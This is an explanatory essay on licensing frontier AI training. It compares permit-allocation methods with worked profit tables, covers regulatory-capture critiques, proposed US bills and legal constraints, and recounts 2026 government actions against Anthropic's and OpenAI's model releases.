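| Method | Who trains | Total profit from the runs | Who receives the rent |
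|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | A, B and C | $21 billion | The government, which collects $12 billion |
| Lottery without resale | Any three | $16.2 billion on average | The winners |
| Lottery with resale | A, B and C | $21 billion | The winners, whose permits are worth $4.5 billion each |
| Grandfathering without resale | B, C and E | $14 billion | B, C and E |
| Grandfathering with resale | A, B and C | $21 billion | B, C and E, whose permits are worth $4.5 billion each |

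Under grandfathering with resale, E sells its permit to A and earns $4.5 billion without training anything. Resale corrects the allocation of training but still leaves E with the money. It also works only if holders are willing to sell to a competitor. A would pay E up to $9 billion, so E would refuse only if it expected to lose more than $7 billion in other business because of A's model.

The United States tried a lottery with resale in the 1980s, when the Federal Communications Commission drew lots for licences to run mobile telephone networks. It received hundreds of thousands of applications, many from people with no plans to build a network. One group won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it to a telephone company for about $41 million. The commission switched to auctions in 1994, and Li notes that the first one raised ten times as much as the Congressional Budget Office had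 predicted.

New York's taxi medallions show what can happen when permits are tradable and permanent. A medallion is a metal plate that licenses a cab to pick up passengers who hail it on the street. The city limited their number in 1937, and by 2014 there were still fewer than 14,000. Owners could sell them, lease them or borrow against them, and the price rose from about $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014.

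Uber arrived in New York in 2011. Its drivers took bookings by phone, which required a different licence, and the city did not cap those licences until 2018. By then, about 80,000 cars were working for Uber and similar companies, and medallions were selling for less than $200,000. Many medallion owners were drivers who had borrowed several hundred thousand dollars to buy one. In 2021 the city agreed to guarantee restructured loans, which cut many of these debts to $170,000.

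Competition was only part of the cause. Brian Rosenthal of the New York Times reported in 2019 that lenders had given drivers loans they could not afford, which pushed prices far above what fares could justify. More than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy by then.

Most of the rent had gone to those who sold medallions before the fall, including the city, which had auctioned some. Late buyers had paid upfront for decades of scarcity, so they stood to lose a great deal from any increase in the number of cabs. Holders of permanent training permits would have the same reason to oppose a looser quota, even if new evidence showed that more training was safe. They would also lose their investment if developers found a way to build equally capable models outside the quota. Permits that lasted one year or one training run would reduce both problems.

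### Awards for safety

If the government awards permits on safety merit, each laboratory submits its plans and test results, and officials rank the applicants. The winners keep the rent unless they have to pay a fee. In the example, a laboratory with a 60% chance of a permit worth $4.5 billion would have reason to spend up to $2.7 billion on its application.

If that money buys better security and monitoring, the government gets what it wanted from the contest. But it could also pay for lobbyists, former officials and reports written to impress the judges. A contest is also harder to judge than an ordinary licence application, which only has to meet a standard. Officials would have to decide whether the third-best applicant was safer than the fourth, with billions of dollars depending on the answer.

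The AI Futures Project would ideally have independent assessors judge each company's risk, but it warns that such judgements are open to abuse. A company could also bribe officials to ignore training beyond a fixed limit on computation, but the group expects this to be easier to catch than a biased judgement about safety, because nobody can prove that such a judgement was biased.

A government that ignored safety and simply sold permits could also get a bad result. Suppose that A's run would cause $20 billion of expected damage to other people, and each of the other runs $1 billion, and that the laboratories would not have to pay for any of it:

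| Method | Who trains | Profit minus expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, or any method with resale | A, B and C | −$1 billion |
| Lottery without resale | Any three | $1.8 billion on average |
| Grandfathering without resale | B, C and E | $11 billion |
| Best possible choice | B, C and D | $13 billion |

Grandfathering does well here only because the dangerous laboratory is new. The auction is now worse than the lottery because the damage is large compared with the differences in profit. Li found the opposite ranking in Beijing. Resale also makes matters worse, since it moves a permit from E to A. The government could avoid both problems by letting only laboratories that had passed a safety review bid for or buy permits.

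Christoph, writing for the World Economic Forum, proposes that a regulator cap the total computation for high-stakes training runs and auction tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would give each developer a multiplier that determines how many permits it needs for a given amount of computation. Developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer, much as banks must hold less capital against safer loans. Some of the revenue could pay for auditors and testing in countries that lack them.

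In the example, suppose A needed three permits for its run because its safeguards were poor. It could then pay at most $3 billion for each, and B, C and D would outbid it, which is the best possible outcome. A would also have a strong reason to become safer before the next auction. But the method works only if evaluators can recognise A's run as the dangerous one, and A would gain billions by persuading them otherwise. Christoph accepts that companies might game such a system but argues that imperfect pricing is still better than none.

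Published proposals to auction or trade training permits are rare, and Christoph's is a short outline without a suggested cap or multipliers. Bornstein and Bedi describe a more detailed cap-and-trade system for AI, but it applies to inference and is meant to save energy and help smaller developers. Companies would get free computation allowances and could sell any they didn't use.

### The charge that licensing protects incumbents

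Critics of AI licensing often say that the largest companies want it to keep competitors out. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, made this accusation the day after Amodei's September essay. In a post in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he says Anthropic and OpenAI already have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission. If they insist on their preferred rules before slowing down, he says he will treat it as a "bid for regulatory capture".

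Critics with differing politics make this accusation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in the liberal magazine Washington Monthly, calls the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, says the companies want "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, 2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that incumbents would write the rules and then shut out newcomers (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

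Il Foglio describes Amodei's plan as an example of raising rivals' costs. Anthropic has volunteered to admit outside evaluators, and this becomes a competitive advantage only if the state makes its rivals do the same. The newspaper also cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their illegal sales. Il Foglio sees Anthropic as both Baptist and bootlegger.

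The argument about costs is sound but limited. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit much more easily than a start-up can. A $20 million audit would take 0.04% of annual revenue at a company that earned $50 billion, but 20% at one that earned $100 million.

History also supports the critics. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Applicants had to show that the public needed their service, and existing airlines could dispute this at hearings. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from new airlines and granted none. Congress removed its power over entry in 1978. An AI regulator that awarded permits on merit and let existing laboratories comment on new applicants could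 easily end up keeping newcomers out too.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as the kind of group that should work inside the companies. The American Conservative says METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Such ties are a good reason for the government, instead of the companies, to choose which evaluator inspects each company, though they do not show that METR's findings are wrong.

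It is harder to show that protection from competitors is the real motive. Anthropic has accepted some setbacks that its rivals have not, including a delay to its next model, and it claims to have given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos models. The critics also have interests. Mark Zuckerberg, who told the laboratories to police themselves without a cartel, runs a competing company. A rule can benefit its supporters and still reduce risk, so the motive matters less than whether the rule blocks competition more than safety requires.

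A common reply is to exempt smaller developers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require outside testing only for models above a computation threshold. The government could block a model only for four specified risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three), and the law would have to protect companies from political favouritism. Townhall warns that Anthropic would clear a threshold based on model size and start-ups would not, but a start-up below such a threshold would not need approval.

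An exemption spares small firms the cost of audits but does not make permits less scarce. A small firm that wanted to challenge the leaders would eventually have to cross the threshold, and under a quota it would then need a permit even if it passed every test. Amodei does not propose a fixed number of permits, so the incumbency objection is stronger against a true quota than against his plan.

Permits that expire would help such a firm, because it could compete for a new one each year. The government could also reserve some for newcomers, as European governments did with emission allowances for new plants. If it reserved one of the three permits in the example for a laboratory without a frontier model and gave the other two to B and C, A could enter in place of E. The government would need a separate method for choosing between A and D for the reserved permit.

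An auction addresses a different part of the criticism, since the public receives most of the rent. It does not guarantee that newcomers win permits. An established laboratory might buy permits it did not plan to use, just to keep a rival from training. The government could prevent this by limiting each company to one permit and cancelling unused permits.

The AI Futures Project's percentage limits avoid the choice between applicants, because every frontier company would keep to the same percentages and none would need a permit. But larger companies could still do more. With a 5% limit, a laboratory with a million chips could use 50,000 of them to make its models more capable, while one with 100,000 could use only 5,000. The smaller laboratory could catch up by buying chips or using them more efficiently, but the rule would not reduce the larger one's advantage.

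## How a licence is applied for, granted and withdrawn

No matter how a government shares out permits, an official has to decide whether a particular laboratory may train a particular model. Congress has never created a procedure for this. Three American proposals contain parts of one, but they differ on what the official may refuse and what happens to a laboratory that trains a model without approval.

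### Three proposals

ControlAI proposes a licence for applications, in addition to its licences for training and for large data centres. Anyone who built a product on a licensed model would need one, and would have to declare the product's purpose and sector. Without the application licence, a company could develop a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for it in a single harmless-looking sector.

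Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill, S. 2938, comes close to licensing because developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing a model, but no official would approve or refuse the release. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. After the tests, the department would give the developer a formal report on the risks, and the developer could release the model even if the report was alarming. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office describes a testing programme of the same name in a broader bill that also covers children's online safety.

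Accounts of the Sanders-Casar bill differ over whether it creates a permit. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, mentions only the ban, the pause and the new department. Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) describes a permit system in which the department would issue credentials for work on advanced AI, which fits Tom's Guide's report of federal authorisation. The accounts are compatible if permits replace the pause once the department has written its rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also describes a pause followed by federal approval, but mentions approval only for deployment.

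| | ControlAI | S. 2938 | Sanders-Casar bill, according to its sponsors and the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Licence above 10²⁵ FLOP | Duty to join the testing programme above 10²⁶ operations | Authorisation, after the pause |
| Before release | Application licence for each product | Compliance with the programme | Approval |
| Power to stop a model | A board can order a shutdown | None | The department can order a company to disconnect, modify or disable it |
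| Penalties | Not specified | At least $1 million a day | Prison, bans from the industry, loss of authorisation, forfeiture |

The sponsors want a legal duty because they distrust voluntary commitments. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, issued by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on 3 September, before OpenAI's pause later that month, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if safeguards fell behind, and says none of them took meaningful steps to honour those promises. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected the same day that a ban would sacrifice both medical advances and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). That objection is stronger against the permanent ban than against a licence that a safe model could obtain.

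Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of both bills would have to reintroduce them. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in November. Wilkins says it is unclear whether the party's moderates will support the Sanders-Casar bill, and President Trump could veto it.

### Which models need a licence

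A law can define the models it covers with a number or leave the definition to officials. S. 2938 would initially cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid it by switching to integer arithmetic. The energy secretary could propose a new definition by rule. Wilkins reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would give the new department total authority to define "advanced" AI and let it move the threshold as the technology changed. Landes gives a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for that bill's pause, but the sponsors' summaries and the other press accounts don't include this figure.

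If the law fixes the threshold above which a training run needs a licence, a laboratory can check its plans against it months in advance, but the threshold will miss more dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Officials with full discretion over which runs need a licence can adapt to these changes, but a laboratory might learn halfway through a run that it needs one. The law could avoid this by applying the threshold in force on the day a run begins. Officials would then have to choose how much notice to give of a change, since a long notice period would let laboratories start runs early to avoid the new threshold.

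The Sanders-Casar bill also has to distinguish models that can get approval from superintelligence, which nobody may build. In early September, the sponsors defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By the time they introduced the bill, they had changed the definition to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A model that only equalled people at most tasks would be banned under the earlier wording but could get approval under the later one.

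ControlAI would ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Taken literally, the ban would cover the coding models developers already use in their research. A regulator would have to define how much help from a model is allowed before it could decide an application.

### What the applicant has to show

Suppose a laboratory plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 87 days on the cluster of 100,000 chips used in earlier examples. The laboratory cannot submit test results for a model that does not exist yet, so its application has to rely on forecasts, smaller trial runs and tests of its previous model.

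The security plan is easier to judge in advance. Smith suggests requiring secure buildings and hardware, limits on who can use the model, programmes to detect disloyal staff, and chips with built-in protection for the model's weights. An inspector can check most of these before training begins. Smith would also require a plan for testing the model at regular intervals during training.

For the risk assessment, a regulator can issue a checklist or ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, like those nuclear operators prepare. Officials can review a checklist quickly, but a developer could complete every item and still miss a danger that isn't on it. A safety case can deal with new dangers, but only reviewers who know almost as much as the developer can find its weak points. ControlAI evidently wants a safety case, although its outline mistakenly says the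 opposite by barring AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made".

The law must also specify whether developers have to prove that a model is safe or officials have to prove that it is dangerous. Smith would grant a deployment licence only if the developer demonstrated that the model would behave safely. But he also says that the science of testing AI is in its infancy, so officials who applied his standard strictly could approve very little. If the burden of proof were on officials, they would have to approve any model whose dangers their tests could not detect. A more workable standard would set out in advance the tests, the passing scores and the protection required for each level of ability.

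Officials also need to see confidential material. S. 2938 would let the Department of Energy demand a model's weights, but handing them over would create another copy that a spy could steal. Testing the model on the developer's own servers avoids the extra copy but gives the developer more control over what the testers see.

### When the deadline passes

Every licensing law needs a rule for what happens if officials do not decide in time. The law can let the applicant proceed, which is approval by default, or make it wait for express approval. If nine laboratories apply and the agency has staff to review six applications in the period allowed, the other three go ahead without review under approval by default, or wait if express approval is required.

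The United States has tried both automatic and explicit approval for new drugs. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors in Europe and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Congress abolished automatic approval for new drugs later that year.

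Drug companies then complained of long delays. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge them fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target times for its reviews. If it misses a target, the drug still has to wait for approval. A clinical trial, by contrast, may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the company's application unless the agency puts it on hold. Default approval is less risky for trials than for drug sales because a trial exposes a limited number of people and officials can halt it. Officials can also halt a training run, but the model's weights may be stolen before they do.

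ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that are substantially similar to existing licences and involve no significant increase in capability, though the product might still need approval from the regulator for its sector. This would save staff time, because thousands of companies might build products on one model. As with a waiting period, officials would have to compare each product with the last one they had fully reviewed. ControlAI sets no deadline for other applications.

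S. 2938 gives the Department of Energy 90 days to set up its programme but sets no deadline for testing a model. The bill requires developers to "participate", so a court might have to decide whether a developer could release its model during testing. Amodei's November outline resembles approval by default, because the authorities would have to act to block a model.

Leaving 100,000 chips idle during a 90-day review would cost a laboratory $432 million, or $4.8 million a day, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour. The laboratory could reduce this cost by using the chips to serve customers while it waited. Federal courts can order an agency to act if it delays unreasonably, but a lawsuit may take longer than the review. A law could instead let officials extend the deadline once, for a fixed period, if they publish their reasons, and require express approval for the largest runs.

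### Inspection during training

A licence for the 87-day run might name the data centre, the maximum FLOP and the dates when the developer must test the model. Under ControlAI's scheme, the data centre would have to track its hardware and verify its customers' identities so that it could refuse to host an unlicensed run.

If inspectors tested the model four times, at equal intervals, about three weeks would pass between tests, and a new ability could appear in that time. The Sanders-Casar bill, as Wilkins describes it, would give the department complete access to a laboratory's physical and digital infrastructure. Amodei would place evaluators inside the companies. Constant access gives earlier warning, but it also gives more people a chance to steal the model, and evaluators who work beside a developer for years may grow reluctant to criticise it.

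The licence should also specify what happens after a worrying test result. If it only requires a report, training continues while officials discuss what to do, but if any surprising score stops the run, developers have a reason to choose easy tests. One solution is to require the developer to stop for a new review if the model exceeds the score forecast in the application by more than a stated margin.

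Unlimited access could also face a challenge under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In 2015 it counted only four, including gun dealing and mining, and refused to add hotels.

### The decision before use or release

Once training is complete, officials can test the actual model. They could refuse permission to release it, limit it to selected customers or require changes. A second decision lets officials correct mistakes in the first, but it adds another delay. If each review took 90 days, our laboratory would need 267 days from application to release, including training.

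By then the company would have spent a great deal on the model and would press hard for approval. Officials might find it easier to attach conditions than to refuse.

S. 2938 defines deployment as giving people outside the developer's custody access to a system. A laboratory could therefore use a new model to help build the next one without breaking the ban on deployment. The energy secretary could still demand information about the new model, because the duty to join the programme applies to anyone who takes steps to start a covered run. The blocking power Amodei proposes would also cover internal use.

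Models still need supervision after release. Smith suggests that licensees monitor what users ask and how the model answers, then report new dangers to the regulator. This would catch some misuse that tests had missed, but it would reduce users' privacy and would not work for open-weight models.

### Renewal, suspension and withdrawal

Longer licences mean less paperwork and let customers rely on the model, but shorter ones give officials more chances to apply new knowledge and replace outdated conditions. ControlAI does not propose how long a licence should last. Under S. 2938, the whole testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

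Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, a licence for a continuing activity stays valid until the agency decides on its renewal, if the holder applies in time. A slow agency would therefore extend an existing model's licence by default, even if it could delay new models indefinitely. Congress could write a different rule for AI.

That law also requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it suspends or withdraws a licence, unless the violation was wilful or public health or safety is threatened. A hearing protects companies from mistakes and from officials with a political grudge, but it would take too long if a model had begun attacking computer networks. An emergency order could take effect immediately and lapse after, say, 30 days unless a judge confirmed it.

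Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous model from the internet, change it or make it inoperable, Tom's Guide reports. ControlAI would give similar shutdown powers to an AI Security Board of experts. Suspending a training run does little harm, because the developer can resume from a saved copy. Switching off a model in service could disrupt hospitals or other customers that depend on it, so officials might give them a short time to move to another model unless the danger was immediate.

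### Penalties and appeals

S. 2938 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, so a court could impose more. At that minimum, a year-long violation would cost $365 million, or 0.7% of annual revenue for a company that took in $50 billion. Such a company might prefer to pay the fine if a release was worth billions.

The Sanders-Casar bill goes much further. According to Tom's Guide, certain decision-makers and unaffiliated people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Wilkins says individuals could also be banned from the industry for ten years. The sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would struggle to treat such penalties as a business expense, but the penalties might discourage staff from reporting an accident. Lower penalties for prompt reporting would reduce that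 problem.

Neither ControlAI nor S. 2938 provides for a special appeal, so ordinary administrative law would probably apply. A company could ask a federal court to overturn a refusal that lacked a reasonable basis. If it won, the judge would usually send the case back to the agency rather than grant the licence, and by then the company's model might be obsolete.

The law must also say whether an order stays in force during an appeal. If every appeal suspended the order, companies would appeal so that they could keep training, but if no appeal did, a mistaken order could destroy a small laboratory before a judge heard the case. Fines may take even longer to impose. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to impose fines for fraud, because defendants had a right to a jury. An AI regulator might face the same obstacle.

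### Who would make the decisions

Smith considers speed perhaps the most important quality in an AI regulator, and speed depends on staff. Most people who understand machine learning work in companies and universities. An agency would need its own engineers and security specialists, and enough computing power to run tests. If it relied on contractors, some might also work for the companies they assessed.

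He thinks either of two existing departments could handle licensing. Commerce has experience with export controls on chips and with testing AI. Energy has supercomputers and national laboratories, and its staff already handle nuclear secrets, which would help them test whether a model reveals any. S. 2938 assigns the role to Energy. Sanders and Casar prefer a new cabinet department with a board of scientific advisers. That department could concentrate on AI but would have to recruit its staff from scratch.

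ControlAI wants an independent agency run by commissioners, with neither party holding more than a narrow majority. The president would nominate them for staggered terms and the Senate would confirm them. These rules would give the agency little independence if a president can dismiss commissioners at will. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued. ControlAI advises against putting the regulator in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with AI companies.

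Industry fees would pay for the agency, following the FDA's example. This would protect it from some budget cuts. But if five laboratories paid equal fees, the agency would lose a fifth of its budget whenever it closed one down. Congress could avoid this by fixing the agency's budget separately and setting the fees to match.

### What existing American law could support

Without a new law, a president who wanted a licensing system would have to rely on statutes written for other purposes. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that these statutes could not support a complete system, though they might support parts of one.

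The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence. The Biden administration based its reporting duty on the act's information-gathering section. Another part of the act lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. In theory, the government could use it to reserve scarce chips for laboratories that met its licensing conditions, or to order other laboratories to put different work first. The Institute for Law & AI says such a use would be unprecedentedly aggressive and is unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid pandemic, officials used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict anything.

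The act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies, and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits. Laboratories could use such an agreement to set a pace for larger training runs, with less antitrust risk than in a private deal. Congress last renewed the act in 2019, extending it until September 2025, so any current use depends on a later extension.

Export-control law already has a working licence system. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need permission to export to some or all countries. Showing a controlled item to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so a control on model weights could affect foreign staff at an American laboratory. But a company that trained a model in the United States with only American staff would not have exported anything. The rules also generally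 exempt published software, which makes them a poor tool for stopping open-weight releases.

Emergency-powers law has a similar gap. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an emergency over a largely foreign threat can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This power might support limits on foreign customers who rent American chips, but it would hardly support a licence for purely domestic training. The act also excludes informational materials, which helped TikTok win its 2020 court case against a ban. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, which makes a broad reading of the act to cover AI less likely to succeed.

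### The major-questions doctrine

Courts have become less willing to find large powers in old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a climate rule that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. It held that, under the major-questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. A licence requirement for all frontier training would be easy to challenge on this ground if it relied on a Cold War power to allocate materials.

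The doctrine would be a much smaller obstacle to a new law that expressly created a training licence. A law that let officials alone define "advanced" AI could still face the objection that Congress had given away its own power. Courts require Congress to give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow, but they usually accept quite general ones, so naming the risks that the licence should reduce would probably be enough.

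### The First Amendment

A rule that requires permission before speech is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to AI models. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rule. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

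Model weights are harder to treat as speech, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument or explanation. A developer who publishes them might reply that other researchers study and build on them. The government would have a stronger case for requiring a licence to train a model, because a company that trains one on its own servers has not yet communicated anything. Its case would be weakest for requiring a licence to publish open weights.

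Courts also examine a licensing rule more strictly if it depends partly on the content of a model's answers, as a rule does when it blocks a model that can produce instructions for making a virus. A FLOP threshold applies regardless of that content. Capability tests track the danger more closely than a compute cap does, but they may be harder to defend in court.

The First Amendment could also require deadlines for licensing decisions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to approve a film within a short fixed period or go to court to stop it. If judges treated the release of a model the same way, the government could not delay it indefinitely by leaving an application undecided. The Court ruled in 2002 that content-neutral permit systems do not need all the safeguards in *Freedman*, so a licence based only on FLOP might be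 exempt from some of them.

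## Licensing in practice: the United States, China and the European Union

In 2026, no American law required companies to get permission before releasing a frontier model, but in June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. China has required approval for public generative AI services since 2023. The European Union does not require approval, but since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to take a model off the European market.

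### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave access only to selected users. The White House then began work on an executive order. According to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*, a draft leaked in May would have given the government access to new models 90 days before release, while some companies wanted 14 days. A group of Republican politicians asked President Trump for stronger measures, including government approval of potentially dangerous systems. The Next Web reports that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he feared the order could "dull America's edge".

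The order he signed on 2 June, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made the review voluntary. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

- The National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability.
- A developer can ask whether its unreleased model is covered.
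- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. This limit covers only the powers in that section, and another clause preserves any authority that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department therefore kept its power over exports.

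The 30-day limit applies to how long officials have access. The order does not require officials to reach a conclusion or developers to wait for one. It also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to sue if officials kept access for longer.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary process could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the dangers. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, expects the opposite problem, that developers will feel obliged to join. The test is classified, so a company can find out whether its model is covered only by asking the government. Having a say in who gets early access is also a commercial advantage.

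### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5, a commercial version of Mythos with strict safeguards, before the voluntary process existed. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those it employed.

Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its customers were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given no specific details of their concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

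The department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These rules let officials impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

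Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the legal basis plausible but unsettled, because it depends on what the government meant to control:

- Weights fit the regulations best. But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected the company's foreign staff and not its ordinary customers.
- Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone to carry out a cyberattack. Whether that justified a ban on all foreign access would depend on how well Anthropic's filters worked.
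- Remote use of software has not traditionally counted as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to it, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not.

David Sacks, giving the government's side, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. He said that the flaw was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and that officials imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about the vulnerabilities before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

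According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official quoted by Axios gave a different condition for lifting the ban: the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Unlike repairing a jailbreak, this was outside Anthropic's control.

Anthropic and the US government were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. This makes it hard to tell how much the controls reflected a judgement about safety rather than a political dispute. A published test result would have helped by letting outsiders compare Fable with GPT-5.5.

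The government partly relented two weeks later. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to give access to named organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Lutnick did not resolve whether an American company exports a model when a foreigner uses it over the internet.

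### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6

Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes these statements as evidence that companies now needed permission.

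The restricted launch lasted 12 days. Eastland and Cook reported in Business Standard in July that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing the Sol version of the model, but they did not specify the changes. They also reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic considered the government's actions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

No known order compelled OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat. The timing supports this, but OpenAI said the limited launch was part of its continuing cooperation with the government, so the idea that it acted out of fear is an inference.

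### A proposed regulator run by the industry

The companies' complaints led the administration to consider a more predictable system. Eastland and Cook report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. The plan followed the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or Finra, a private body that oversees brokerage firms. The firms fund Finra, and the SEC supervises it.

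Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan that week. Independent technical experts would review models, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to design tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Industry funding would let it pay for scarce experts and computing power. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.

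A body like this could publish its tests and apply them to every developer, which would address the complaint about improvised decisions. It would also let the largest companies help write the rules for their smaller competitors. The Treasury plan did not specify which tests the body would run, who would fund it or what role the SEC would have, given that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held at the time.

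People who wanted less oversight also opposed the proposal. While the White House was reviewing it, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. Sacks criticised America for "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for government approval of models. No such regulator was known to exist by early December.

### The unpublished framework

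Officials finished the voluntary review framework by its 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies later that month but largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

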